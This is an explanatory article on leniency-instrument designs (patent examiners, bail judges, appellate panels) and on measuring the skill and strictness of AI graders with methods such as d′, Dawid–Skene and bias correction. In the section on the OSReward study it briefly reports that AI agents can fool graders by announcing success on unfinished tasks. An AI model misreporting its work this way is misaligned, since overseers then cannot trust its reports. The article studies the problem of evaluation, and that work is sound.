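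effect of approval = difference in incident rates / difference in approval rates = (5% − 4%) / (80% − 60%) = 5%.

Both incident rates include the changes that the reviewer rejected, because random assignment makes the two sets of submitted changes comparable, but not the two sets of approved ones.

For every 100 changes, the lenient reviewer approves 20 more than the stricter one and causes one more incident. If the method's assumptions hold, the changes that only the lenient reviewer would approve cause incidents 5% of the time. The company still has to decide whether 20 extra changes are worth one extra incident.

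About 6.7% of the changes the strict reviewer approves cause incidents (four in 60). Oddly, the changes it rejects but the lenient reviewer approves cause incidents less often. The strict reviewer may be bad at spotting risk, or it may accept more risk when a change is valuable.

If rejecting a change can also cause an incident, for example by leaving a bug unfixed, the 5% measures the incidents that approval causes minus those it prevents.

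The estimate needs a lot of data because dividing by 20% multiplies any chance error in the incident rates by five. With 1,000 changes per reviewer, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points either way, which would make the 5% estimate nearly useless. With 10,000 changes each, the margin would be about three points.

### From two reviewers to a patent office

Real courts and agencies have many decision-makers and rarely assign cases purely at random. *Leniency Designs* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, 2026) sets out a procedure for such data and applies it to the US Patent Office, reanalyzing an earlier study of whether getting a patent makes a startup more inventive. Simply comparing startups that got patents with those that didn't would mislead, because inventive firms submit stronger applications and would probably file more patents later anyway. Examiners approved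 65% of the 32,514 first-time applications in the data.

The patent office sends each application to a group of specialists called an art unit. Many art units then assign applications to examiners by the last digit of the serial number, or give the next one to whoever is free. Neither rule depends on how good the invention is. But different art units handle different technologies, and their staff change over time, so Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues compare examiners only within the same art unit and year.

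They then check whether lenient and strict examiners received similar applications. Only one of eight characteristics differed by more than chance would usually produce, which is unremarkable across eight tests. A difference in earlier venture capital funding would have been a serious worry, but there was hardly any. Some checks were too weak to be reassuring. Only 1,206 applications had a decision from the Japanese patent office, and the standard error of that comparison (the typical size of its chance error) was 126 percentage points, when the largest possible real difference is 100.

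The next step is to estimate each examiner's leniency, where the usual method, two-stage least squares, can go wrong. It predicts each decision from the approval rate of the examiner who made it, then estimates how later outcomes vary with those predictions. Suppose all examiners are equally lenient and each handles five applications. One examiner happens to receive several strong applications and approves four of the five, and so looks lenient. The firms that submitted the strong applications go on to file many more patents because they were already inventive. Leniency then appears to make firms more inventive, so the estimate still has the bias that the method was supposed to remove.

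How much of it returns depends on the first-stage F statistic, which compares the variation in examiners' approval rates with the variation that chance alone would produce. Its expected value, E[F], is about 1 if all examiners are equally lenient. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues give this rule of thumb:

bias of two-stage least squares ≈ bias of ordinary regression / E[F].

An ordinary regression here compares approved and refused firms directly, with the same controls. If it overstates the effect of a patent by ten percentage points and E[F] is 5, two-stage least squares overstates the effect by about 20% as much, or two points. The full rule also divides by 1 − R², where R² is the share of the variation in decisions that the examiners explain, which is usually close to zero. The rule assumes that the unexplained part of the outcome varies equally in all cases.

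The remedy is to leave out the case at hand. If an examiner approved three of five applications, including this one, her leniency for this application is two out of four. Researchers also have to subtract the art unit's average approval rate. If that average still includes the application, approving it makes its examiner look slightly strict compared with her colleagues, which creates bias in the opposite direction. The unbiased jackknife instrumental variables estimator (UJIVE), which Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues recommend, leaves the application out of both calculations.

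When cases arrive in batches, the evaluator has to leave out the whole batch. In the weekend bail hearings that Chyn and colleagues study in Miami, a single judge hears all the cases of one type on a given day. Judges are therefore randomly assigned to days rather than to individual defendants, so the margin of error should reflect the number of days.

Many researchers discard a result if its F statistic is below 10. In simulations by Chyn and colleagues, this screen made the remaining results less reliable. When judges barely differed in leniency, about half of the leave-one-out results that passed the screen had a 95% confidence interval that missed the true effect. Chyn and colleagues suggest checking only that cases assigned to apparently lenient judges get the lenient decision more often.

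### What a first patent did for startups

The table gives the estimated effects of approval in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

| Effect on the chance that the startup later | UJIVE | Two-stage least squares | Ordinary regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies for another patent | 17.3 (5.5) | 23.2 (1.6) | 23.4 (0.6) |
| Gets another patent | 25.9 (5.0) | 24.0 (1.4) | 22.3 (0.5) |
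| Has a later patent cited | 18.3 (4.9) | 17.3 (1.4) | 16.4 (0.5) |

Ordinary regression, two-stage least squares and UJIVE all find that a first patent leads to more inventions. Two-stage least squares has far smaller standard errors than UJIVE, but they overstate its precision because it partly reproduces the ordinary regression, whose standard errors are also small. In five of the six outcomes that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues examine, the two-stage least squares estimate lies between the other two.

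UJIVE's estimate for later applications is compatible with any effect between about 7 and 28 points, a range wide enough to include the ordinary regression's estimate of 23.4. The reanalysis is therefore good evidence that patents help startups, but weak evidence that the ordinary regression was wrong.

The last step is to ask whom the estimate describes. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues can't identify the firms whose results depended on the examiner, but they can estimate the group's average characteristics. The group resembled the full sample in funding and technology. Among applications also filed in Europe, the European office approved 37% overall but an estimated 20% in this group. The gap could easily be due to chance. If it is real, the estimates apply mainly to weaker applications.

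### When a decision-maker does more than decide

The method assumes that decision-makers affect the outcome only through the decision being studied. Economists call this the exclusion restriction. Chyn and colleagues give the example of a bail judge who also decides whether to appoint a public defender. If judges who release more people also appoint more defenders, their defendants may avoid conviction because they have a lawyer, and an evaluator would wrongly credit the release.

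Even a small side effect can distort the estimate badly. Suppose the strict code reviewer also repairs bugs in the changes it approves, and this prevents incidents in 0.5% of all changes sent to it. Without the repairs, its incident rate would have been 4.5% instead of 4%, and the formula would have given (5% − 4.5%) / 20%, or 2.5%, instead of 5%. The company would have attributed twice as many incidents to the extra approvals as they caused.

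Side effects do less harm if they are unrelated to leniency. If strict and lenient judges appoint public defenders equally often, the lawyers' influence doesn't distort the comparison between the judges. Evaluators can check this for any recorded side effect. For example, patent examiners may differ in speed as well as leniency, and a quick decision could itself help a startup. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest running the same analysis with the length of the review as the outcome. Side effects that nobody recorded, such as a judge's stern warning to the defendant, are harder to rule out.

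### When strict judges are sometimes lenient

In its usual form, the method also assumes monotonicity, which for patents means that all examiners would rank applications in the same order and differ only in how high they set the threshold for approval. But examiners assess usefulness, novelty and non-obviousness, and may weigh these differently. Their rankings can also differ because some examiners are more skilled than others.

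In the code example, approval rates of 80% and 60% are also possible if 30% of submitted changes would be approved only by the lenient reviewer and 10% only by the strict one. Suppose that 6% of the first group would cause incidents, and 8% of the second. The first group then adds 1.8 incidents per 100 submissions to the lenient reviewer's total, and the second adds 0.8 to the strict reviewer's. The difference is still one incident, so the formula still gives 5%, which is lower than the true rate in either group.

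The formula goes wrong because it subtracts the second group's incidents, giving those changes a negative weight. It could even get the direction of the effect wrong. If the rates were 4% and 15%, the lenient reviewer would have fewer incidents overall, and approving changes would seem to prevent incidents.

With more than two decision-makers, a weaker condition is enough to avoid negative weights. Frandsen, Lefgren and Leslie (2023), in *Judging Judge Fixed Effects*, propose what is now called average monotonicity. For each case, the judges who would approve it must be at least as lenient, on average, as those who would refuse it. Suppose five judges with equal caseloads approve 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70% of cases. If only the judges at 40%, 60% and 70% would approve a particular case, ordinary monotonicity fails, because the judge at 50% would refuse a case that the stricter judge at 40%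 would approve. Average monotonicity holds, because the approving judges average 57% and the refusing judges 40%. It would fail for a case that only the judges at 30% and 60% would approve.

*Monotonicity among Judges* (Sigstad, 2026) checks both conditions in courts where several judges vote on the same case. The violation rates refer to cases on which the judges disagreed, according to *Are strict judges always strict?* (2026), BI Norwegian Business School's summary of his research.

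| | São Paulo Appeal Court | Brazilian Superior Court | US Supreme Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges voting | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| Cases | 1,306 | 76 | 1,516 |
| Monotonicity fails | 35% | 49% | 42% |
| Average monotonicity fails | 11% | 9% | 4% |
| Total negative weight | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

The first failure rate is high partly because one pair of judges in the wrong order is enough for a case to fail. Nine justices form 36 pairs, and in the Supreme Court cases that violate monotonicity, only about three are out of order, and the other pairs usually outweigh them.

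The last row shows how much the violations can bias an estimate. Suppose a decision changes the outcome by 30 percentage points in most cases, but by 60 points in those that violate average monotonicity. Sigstad's approach calculates the error by multiplying the negative weight by the difference between the two effects. In São Paulo, the error would be 0.09 × 30, or about 2.7 points, so the estimate would be about 27 instead of 30. In the Supreme Court, the error would be about 0.3 points.

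This is the best available evidence that leniency studies remain reliable when monotonicity is violated, but it comes from panels, where judges influence one another. In São Paulo, Fischman's method implies that two judges must disagree on at least 7% of cases when they vote first. When they sit on the same panel, they disagree on only 0.6%. Sigstad therefore has to assume that judges are as likely to suppress a disagreement that violates monotonicity as any other. If a usually strict judge finds it easier to stay silent when he is the lenient one, the true violation rate is higher than the estimate.

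*Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* (Mungan, 2026) adds a theoretical case against average monotonicity. Mungan shows that judges who update their beliefs rationally will violate it if the evidence they perceive is symmetric and they don't start with strong presumptions. He quotes the economist Guido Imbens, who helped develop the theory behind the method and said in his Nobel lecture that monotonicity was "not so plausible" in leniency studies. Mungan's result is compatible with Sigstad's, because violations can be common without distorting the estimate much.

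### Tests that usually pass

Frandsen and colleagues test the assumptions by comparing judges' leniency with their defendants' outcomes. If two judges are equally lenient and monotonicity holds, they must make the same decisions, so their defendants should fare equally well on average. If their leniency differs by five percentage points, the rate of a yes-or-no outcome such as conviction can differ by at most five points. Suppose two bail judges each detain 40% of defendants, but courts later convict 50% of one judge's defendants and 60% of the other's. If that gap is too large to be chance, at least one assumption is false. The test can't show which one, since unequal caseloads, side effects and different rankings could all produce the gap.

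Coulibaly, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design*, get more from the same data by examining decisions and outcomes together. If the assumptions hold in the code example, the share of all changes that are approved and then cause incidents should be at least as high for the lenient reviewer as for the strict one, and so should the share that are approved and cause none. The shares are 5% against 4% and 75% against 56%, so the example passes. On existing bail data, the test rejected the assumptions for robbery, drug selling and drug possession.

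Researchers learn much less from a passed test than from a failed one. In the code example, the version where reviewers rank changes differently has exactly the same approval and incident rates as the original, so it passes both tests. Sigstad found the same weakness in real votes. He treated each vote as if it came from a separate case and ran the tests that researchers normally use. Judges who were strict on drug crimes also tended to be strict on other crimes, as monotonicity requires. He then ran Frandsen and colleagues' test on individual panels, using invented outcomes that made the violations as harmful as possible, and it did not come close to rejecting. A version that pooled the panels did reject, but it needs an extra assumption that cannot hold in those courts.

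Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues test average monotonicity instead, by checking whether the method produces impossible results, such as a negative share of firms with a given outcome. Their patent data passed the test, though they acknowledge that it will probably catch only gross violations.

### Using the method on AI systems

With AI systems, evaluators can observe what these tests only let them infer. The software company could run both reviewers on every change and toss a coin to decide whose verdict counts. It would then know which changes only the lenient reviewer approves and which only the strict one does. It would release about half of each group, so it could count their incidents and find the 6% and 8% directly, without using the formula or assuming monotonicity.

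Researchers can only approximate this with people. *Testing Identifying Assumptions in Examiner IV Designs* (2026) registers an experiment that would test the method's assumptions by giving Polish prosecutors invented cases. An AI reviewer can instead judge the actual change without knowing whether its verdict will count.

A company that can run the coin-toss experiment should therefore run it. The leniency instrument is most useful for existing logs, in which only one model reviewed each change. The company may still be able to check monotonicity by running both models several times on the old changes, if it has kept the same model versions and the information the models would have seen.

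The logs are useful only if changes were assigned to reviewers at random. Assigning them by the last digit of an identification number works as well for AI reviewers as it does for patent examiners. Many companies instead send difficult work to a stronger model. If the strict reviewer's incident rate rose from 4% to 5% because it received riskier changes, the formula would give zero, and the lenient reviewer's extra approvals would seem harmless. Controlling for difficulty helps only if the log contains everything the routing system used.

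A company may also have only two or three distinct models. Each model then handles thousands of cases, so the evaluator can measure its leniency precisely, which nearly eliminates the bias in two-stage least squares. But monotonicity matters more, because with two models, average monotonicity is the same as ordinary monotonicity, and no other pairs can outweigh a violation. Running 50 copies of one model doesn't help, because they all share its leniency.

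Researchers can get more variation in leniency by having a single model give each change a risk score and varying the approval threshold at random. If the score for a given change is fixed, any change that passes a strict threshold also passes a lenient one, so monotonicity is guaranteed. Changing the model's instructions to make it stricter doesn't guarantee this, because the new wording may also change how it ranks the changes.

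When a vendor updates an AI reviewer, an evaluator should treat each version as a separate reviewer and compare only versions that handled changes during the same period. Suppose the new version approves 60% of changes where the old one approved 80%. Incidents could fall after the update because the programmers had moved on to less risky work, not because the new version is stricter.

Reviewers that rewrite code violate the exclusion restriction, as in the bug-repair example. Written comments can also violate it if programmers act on them. The company could ask the reviewers for only a verdict during the study, but the results would then describe a service it doesn't normally use.

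Resubmission is easier to handle. If programmers resubmit rejected changes until some reviewer approves them, the evaluator should group changes by the first reviewer and count eventual approvals. Suppose 90% of the changes that go first to the lenient reviewer are eventually approved, compared with 80% of those that go first to the strict one. The same one-point difference in incidents would then imply a rate of 10% rather than 5%. But this works only if the strict reviewer's first rejection doesn't lead programmers to improve the code.

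The estimate also may not predict the effect of a new policy. If the company told the strict reviewer to approve 70% of changes, the extra 10% might be safer or riskier than the average change on which the reviewers now differ. *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (2025) addresses this problem for policies such as a quota for releasing defendants. Its method analyzes each judge's decisions separately, so it doesn't require monotonicity between judges.

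AI graders are harder to study this way because a score has no effect until somebody acts on it. Suppose a university randomly assigned each scholarship essay to either a lenient or a strict AI grader, and gave scholarships to everyone who scored above a fixed mark. It could then estimate how the scholarship affected graduation among students whose award depended on which grader they got, but it still wouldn't know which grader had marked the essays correctly.

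## Separating a decision-maker's skill from its strictness

Suppose two AI graders check the same 100 pieces of work, 20 of which are bad. The first grader flags 18 of the bad pieces (90%) and 4 of the 80 good ones (5%). The second flags 10 of the bad pieces (50%) and 12 of the good ones (15%). Both flag 22 pieces, so they are equally strict, but the first makes 6 mistakes and the second makes 22.

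A leniency instrument can't compare the skill of two graders who approve work at the same rate, because its formula divides by the difference in their approval rates. An evaluator who knew which pieces were bad could compare the graders' skill directly. Otherwise, the evaluator needs either assumptions about how graders go wrong or later events that expose some of their mistakes. Economists have used later events to study doctors, while research on AI graders mostly relies on assumptions.

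### Radiologists and missed pneumonia

*Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2022) studies radiologists who read chest X-rays at US veterans' hospitals. An X-ray usually goes to whichever radiologist is on duty, so radiologists who work at the same hospital at similar times see comparable patients.

When a radiologist misses pneumonia, the mistake is often discovered because the patient gets sicker and comes back. Chan and colleagues counted a miss whenever a patient left without a pneumonia diagnosis and received one within ten days. The opposite mistake goes undetected, because a healthy patient who takes antibiotics she didn't need stays healthy.

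Random assignment lets researchers work out the hidden mistakes from the visible ones. For example, two hypothetical radiologists might each see 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have pneumonia.

| | Dr. Hale | Dr. Innes |
|---|---|---|
| Patients diagnosed | 140 | 230 |
| Pneumonia missed | 8 | 28 |
| Pneumonia found | 92 | 72 |
| Healthy patients diagnosed | 48 | 158 |

The hospital's records contain only the first two rows. But if both doctors had the same number of sick patients, Innes found 20 fewer cases than Hale, because she missed 20 more. She made 90 more diagnoses, so she must have diagnosed pneumonia in 110 more healthy people. This calculation works even if nobody knows how many patients were sick. Innes made more mistakes of both kinds, so a greater fear of missing pneumonia can't explain her record.

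Statisticians make such comparisons by drawing a curve for each doctor. The vertical axis shows the true positive rate, the share of sick patients whom the doctor diagnoses with pneumonia, and the horizontal axis shows the false positive rate, the share of healthy patients whom she diagnoses with it. Hale has a true positive rate of 92% and a false positive rate of 5%, while Innes has rates of 72% and 18%. A doctor who became readier to diagnose would move up and to the right along her own curve, finding more pneumonia and mislabeling more healthy people. Her position on the curve therefore shows how strict she is, and a more skilled doctor has a higher curve.

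Chan and colleagues found that radiologists with higher diagnosis rates also missed more cases. If all radiologists had the same curve, those who diagnosed more would miss fewer, so radiologists must differ in skill, and the less skilled ones tend to diagnose more. The finding also rules out monotonicity, because a doctor who diagnosed everyone her colleague diagnosed couldn't miss more cases than he did. Coulibaly and colleagues test for this kind of contradiction.

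The differences between radiologists were large. Moving a patient from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates to one at the 90th would raise the chance of a diagnosis from 8.9% to 12.3%. Moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile of miss rates would raise the chance of a missed diagnosis from 0.2% to 1.8%.

When one doctor misses fewer cases than another but mislabels more healthy people, comparing their skill depends on the shape of the curve, so Chan and colleagues had to assume a shape. In their model, each X-ray gives the radiologist a noisy signal of the patient's condition, and she diagnoses pneumonia if the signal passes her threshold. Skill is how closely the signal matches the patient's true condition. Preference is how much worse she considers a miss than a needless diagnosis. Her skill and preference together determine her threshold. The estimates imply that radiologists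 consider a miss several times worse than a needless diagnosis. This explains why less skilled radiologists diagnose pneumonia more often, since they are more often unsure and diagnose it to avoid a miss.

With this model, Chan and colleagues calculated that eliminating differences in skill would reduce the variation in diagnosis rates by 39% and in miss rates by 78%. I would trust these percentages less than the finding that radiologists who diagnose pneumonia more often also miss more cases, because only the percentages depend on the shape of the curve. Both results depend on the ten-day rule, which can misclassify patients who recover without treatment, go to another hospital or catch pneumonia after the X-ray. These errors distort the comparison only if they are more common among some radiologists' patients than others'.

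A hospital that saw only the diagnosis rates might tell Innes to diagnose 140 patients, as Hale does. Suppose she drops her 90 least certain diagnoses, and 15 of those patients have pneumonia. She would then miss 43 cases instead of 28, while 75 healthy people would avoid a needless diagnosis. If a miss is seven times as bad as a needless diagnosis, the change would do more harm than good. Raising Hale to 230 diagnoses would also do harm if only five of the 90 extra patients were sick. Chan and colleagues found that improving skill does more good than uniform guidelines. A company that tunes all its AI graders to flag the same share of work could do similar harm.

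### Lenient graders and weak graders

An evaluator with trusted labels can place AI graders on such a curve directly. For *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,019 recordings of AI agents carrying out tasks on computers and phones. Three people labeled each run as a success or a failure, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. Then 27 models judged the same runs.

The models accepted an unfinished task in two-thirds of their errors. Wrongful acceptances outnumbered wrongful rejections three to one, and two to one among the strongest graders. The share of failed runs can't explain this imbalance, since it was only 57%.

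A standard measure called d′ ("d-prime") separates a grader's skill from its leniency. Like Chan and colleagues' model, it assumes that good and bad work give the grader signals that follow two overlapping bell curves. d′ is the distance between the centers of those curves, in standard deviations. To calculate it, an evaluator converts the share of good work accepted and the share of bad work caught into positions on a standard bell curve, then adds them. A grader that guesses scores zero. The two graders in the opening example, which have identical flag rates, score 2.9 and 1.0.

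Applying d′ to four of the models in Sun and colleagues' results gives the following table.

| | Runs accepted | Successes accepted | Failures caught | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46% | 91.1% | 88.9% | 89.7% | 2.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53% | 97.5% | 80.3% | 87.7% | 2.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 53% | 95.5% | 79.2% | 85.9% | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 43% | 82.5% | 87.2% | 85.2% | 2.1 |

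Of the runs, 43% were successes, and GPT-5.4-mini accepts almost exactly that share, but it is the least skilled of the four graders. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is less accurate than Claude Opus 4.8 because it is more lenient. Sonnet's d′ is slightly higher, though the difference could be due to chance. The distinction matters because leniency is easier to fix than a lack of skill. A company could ask a lenient grader for a score and raise the pass mark, but changing the pass mark would not make a weak grader more skilled.

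Sun and colleagues attribute the leniency to the agents' own accounts of what they did. Removing the written record of an agent's thoughts and actions changed 22.7% of verdicts. Showing the graders different screenshots changed 5–7%, about as many as running the same grader twice. They conclude that an agent can fool a grader by announcing success at the end. That is plausible, but the written record also contains the agent's actions, which a grader should read. Changing only the final announcement would test the explanation directly.

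The graders did much worse on 284 difficult runs, most of which the human annotators had disagreed about. The best grader was right on 69.7% of these, no better than a grader that called every run a failure.

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) found an even stronger tendency to accept in a different task. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 180 short science answers against lists of ten points that each answer might contain. It gave credit for 10.4% of the missing points and denied credit for only 0.1% of those present. Yet the same model was one of the stricter graders on Sun and colleagues' runs, where it rejected 19% of the successful runs. An evaluator therefore has to measure a grader's leniency on the task at hand, with the instructions the grader will get in use, because Gupta and colleagues found that even a stated consequence can shift its verdicts.

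### Inferring skill from agreement

Trusted labels take a lot of human work, about 800 hours in the case of Sun and colleagues. Many evaluators therefore try to estimate graders' skill from their verdicts alone, using a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. Dawid and Skene's example was a group of anesthetists assessing whether patients were fit for surgery.

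The method assumes that each piece of work has a true status that nobody observes, and that each grader has a fixed chance of making each kind of mistake. It starts with a guess at each true status, such as the majority verdict. It then estimates every grader's error rates as if the guesses were correct. Next, it uses those rates to improve the guesses, giving more weight to graders who seem accurate. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing.

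It may seem odd that agreement could reveal accuracy, but a simple version shows how. Suppose three graders are each equally accurate on good and bad work, and make their mistakes independently. Let a₁, a₂ and a₃ be their accuracies, and let c₁₂ be twice the rate at which the first two agree, minus one. Then

c₁₂ = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1), and likewise for the other pairs, which gives (2a₁ − 1)² = c₁₂ × c₁₃ / c₂₃.

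If the first and second graders agree on 74% of the work, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%, the formula puts their accuracies at 90%, 80% and 70%, respectively. The evaluator has to assume that the graders do better than chance, because accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce the same agreement rates.

The independence assumption matters much more. If their errors were independent, the second and third graders in this example would both be wrong on 6% of the work. Suppose instead that they share a weakness and are both wrong on 12%, while their accuracies stay at 80% and 70%. They then agree 74% of the time, and the formula gives the three graders accuracies of 78%, 92% and 78%. It rates the second grader best and ties the most accurate grader with the least accurate, because it counts shared mistakes as evidence of skill.

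### When graders make the same mistakes

AI graders do share mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority choice of 100 people. On 1,000 items, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. The loss of information follows from a formula that survey statisticians use:

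effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

where k is the number of graders and ρ the average correlation. Nine graders with a correlation of 0.39 are worth about 2.2 independent ones, and no number of graders with that correlation could be worth more than 2.6.

A majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time. Kohli estimated that nine independent models with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but if their errors were independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. The Dawid–Skene method and weighted voting closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual and estimated accuracy, even with access to the correct answers.

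Some of the answers counted as shared errors may not be wrong. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so if nine models all chose an answer favored by 45 of the 100 people, that would count as nine mistakes. Human annotators' errors were far more independent by the same measure, equivalent to between four and six votes, possibly because people split over an ambiguous sentence while the models all read it the same way. Even then, unanimous panels of models would be less informative than they look.

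More accurate graders don't necessarily make more independent mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared graders' choices between pairs of AI answers with trusted labels. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies and were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Together they were worth 1.4 independent graders. Ten weaker graders, made from five open-weight models with two prompts each, were together worth about 3.5.

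Wrong labels might explain part of the high correlation among the best graders. If three graders made independent mistakes on 5% of items and 3% of the labels were wrong, their apparent errors would correlate at about 0.33, because all three would usually be marked wrong on the mislabeled items. Hossain and colleagues found that adding wrong labels at random barely changed their result for the ten weaker graders, but wrong labels matter more for accurate graders, whose own mistakes are rarer.

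Shared errors can also make a comparison look more certain than it is. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 pairs of answers, each with ten votes. They found a statistically significant difference in 79% of the draws when they treated the 1,000 votes as independent, but in only 52% when they treated each pair as one observation. Evaluators can avoid this mistake by counting items instead of votes, which doesn't require estimating any correlation.

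Effective votes measure how much independent information a panel has. Adding weaker graders to six frontier ones doubled the panel's effective votes, from 1.9 to 3.8, and raised the accuracy of its majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three graders from different companies still did better by themselves, at 93.3%, so a majority vote may use a panel's information badly.

*From Many Voices to One* offers a statistical model that estimates the true quality of each answer together with the correlations between graders and the influence of features such as length. The method reduced errors in the combined scores by up to 25%. A method like this can correct for a preference that graders share only if someone thought to measure it.

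### Including the grader in the scoring model

Some evaluators avoid the effect of strictness by asking graders which of two answers is better. A grader can't be lenient to both sides of a comparison, so its choices reflect only its skill and its biases. But the evaluator then learns only which answer is better, not whether either is good enough.

*A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* adapts the usual model for such comparisons, the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, which is similar to the rating system used in chess. Each AI system i has a quality score sᵢ, and each grader k has a discrimination parameter γₖ that measures how sharply it responds to differences in quality. The chance that grader k prefers system i to system j is

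1 / (1 + e^(−γₖ(sᵢ − sⱼ))).

If two systems' quality scores differ by one, a grader with γ = 2 chooses the better system 88% of the time, and one with γ = 0.2 chooses it 55% of the time. The method estimates all the scores and parameters together, so erratic graders have less influence.

Treating these two graders as equals would distort the scores. Their pooled votes favor the better system 72% of the time when the gap in quality is one and 79% when it is two. A model with a single level of discrimination would estimate the second gap as only about 1.4 times the first, when it is actually twice as large. In simulations, adding comparisons narrowed the ordinary model's 95% confidence intervals around the wrong values, so they contained the true values less often.

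The discrimination parameter can mislead when graders share a bias. If most graders reward length, the ranking will partly measure length, and a grader that rightly ignores length will seem erratic and lose influence because the model can't detect the shared bias.

*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, takes a broader approach. It treats each score as the sum of several influences, including the system that wrote the answer, the grader, the question and the answer's length. It estimates these influences on a hidden continuous scale, along with the cutpoints that divide the scale into grades such as 1 to 10. The method is Bayesian, so it produces a range of plausible values for each influence.

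Suppose human graders give system A an average of 7 and system B an average of 6, while an AI grader built on A gives the same systems 6.5 and 4.5. The AI grader is one point stricter on average, which is its grader effect. If strictness were the only difference, it would have given 6 and 5. It instead scored A half a point higher and B half a point lower, which suggests that it favors its own model.

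The regression can also show why graders disagree. If one grader always scores two points lower than another, the two will have a poor agreement score even if they rank every answer the same way. Dubois and colleagues remove each grader's average strictness and recalculate the agreement. In their example, agreement rises sharply, so the graders disagreed mainly about how generous to be.

The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* uses simulated data in its examples, so it demonstrates the method without showing how common these biases are. Because the method measures an AI grader against human graders, an accurate AI grader will look harsh if the humans are all too generous. According to the paper, the same approach works for pass-or-fail verdicts and for counts of mistakes. The institute has released the software.

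### Correcting a grader with a few trusted labels

Once an evaluator knows a grader's error rates, she can correct its results with the formula used earlier for reversals:

share of bad work = (flag rate − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate).

For the first of the two graders with equal flag rates, this gives (22% − 5%) / (90% − 5%), or 20%. For the second, it gives (22% − 15%) / (50% − 15%), also 20%. If the evaluator overestimates each grader's false positive rate by five points, however, the first result falls to 15% and the second to about 7%. The correction is therefore less reliable for less accurate graders, even though they need it more.

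Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, try to limit such errors. They combine a small set of work checked by both people and the grader with a much larger set checked only by the grader. They then estimate the share of bad work and the grader's two error rates by choosing the values that make all these verdicts most probable, while keeping each error rate within a range based on the human labels. If the grader flagged five of ten pieces that people had labeled bad, its estimated true positive rate would have to lie between about 34% and 66%.

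These ranges have only a 75% chance of containing the true rate, so they sometimes push the estimate the wrong way, but they also stop it from drifting to implausible values when there are few labels. The method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, or by up to about 30% in a version that estimates error rates separately for verdicts given with different levels of confidence. These figures correspond to reductions of about 5% and 16% in the typical size of an error. The gains are useful but modest, as one would expect when the ranges come from the same human labels as everything else.

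A simpler correction estimates only the grader's average bias. Suppose a grader passes 85% of 10,000 answers. On 200 answers that people have also checked, the grader passes 86% and the people pass 78%. The evaluator subtracts this eight-point difference from 85% and reports 77%.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) calculated in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that when a grader is used in this way, each trusted label is worth at most 1 / (1 − ρ²) labels, even with unlimited grader verdicts. Here ρ is now the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the truth. Although the two graders that flag 22 pieces have the same flag rate, 200 trusted labels are worth up to about 610 with the more skilled grader and up to about 225 with the less skilled one.

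Dorner and colleagues prove, as their main theorem, that if a grader is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, ρ² can't exceed one half, so the grader can at most double the value of the trusted labels. Here the work is good 80% of the time, so the limit applies to the less skilled grader, which agrees with the truth 78% of the time, but not to the more skilled one, which is right 94% of the time.

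This is a problem for using existing models to evaluate new ones, since a new model may well be better than its grader. The theorem doesn't rule out using graders that find it much easier to check work than to produce it. It applies to pass-or-fail scores and to methods without systematic bias, so it doesn't strictly limit Shen and colleagues' method, which accepts some bias to reduce chance error.

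Dorner and colleagues also explain why high agreement isn't enough. A grader that agrees with the truth 90% of the time could make all its mistakes in favor of one model and against another, overrating the first by ten points and underrating the second by ten. Without more information, an evaluator could trust its ranking only for models more than 20 points apart. Graders may even reverse a ranking. Suppose a grader marks answers against its own solutions, and every new model gets right everything the grader gets right. On a yes-or-no question that the grader gets wrong, a model with the right answer loses a point. Better models answer more of these questions correctly, so they get lower scores.

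### What verdicts alone cannot settle

*Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) shows that whether an evaluator with no trusted labels can even rank systems correctly depends on the grading scale.

A pass-or-fail grader can rank systems if it makes each kind of mistake at the same rate for every system and is more likely to pass good work than bad. If it flags 22% of one system's work and 30% of another's, the second system must be worse, but how much worse depends on the grader's error rates. With the error rates of the more skilled grader, 20% of the first system's work and 29% of the second's would be bad. With those of the less skilled one, the figures would be 20% and 43%.

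With three or more grades, even the order can be impossible to determine. Suppose a grader gives two systems these marks on 100 answers each:

| Grade | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (good) | 40 | 24 |
| 2 (middling) | 20 | 48 |
| 1 (bad) | 40 | 28 |

If every mark is correct, X is better, with an average of 2.00 against 1.96. But if the grader wrongly marks a fifth of middling answers as bad, X really has 25 middling answers and 35 bad ones, while Y has 60 and 16. The true averages are then 2.05 for X and 2.08 for Y, so Y is better. Both explanations fit the marks exactly, and more marks from the same grader wouldn't help us choose between them.

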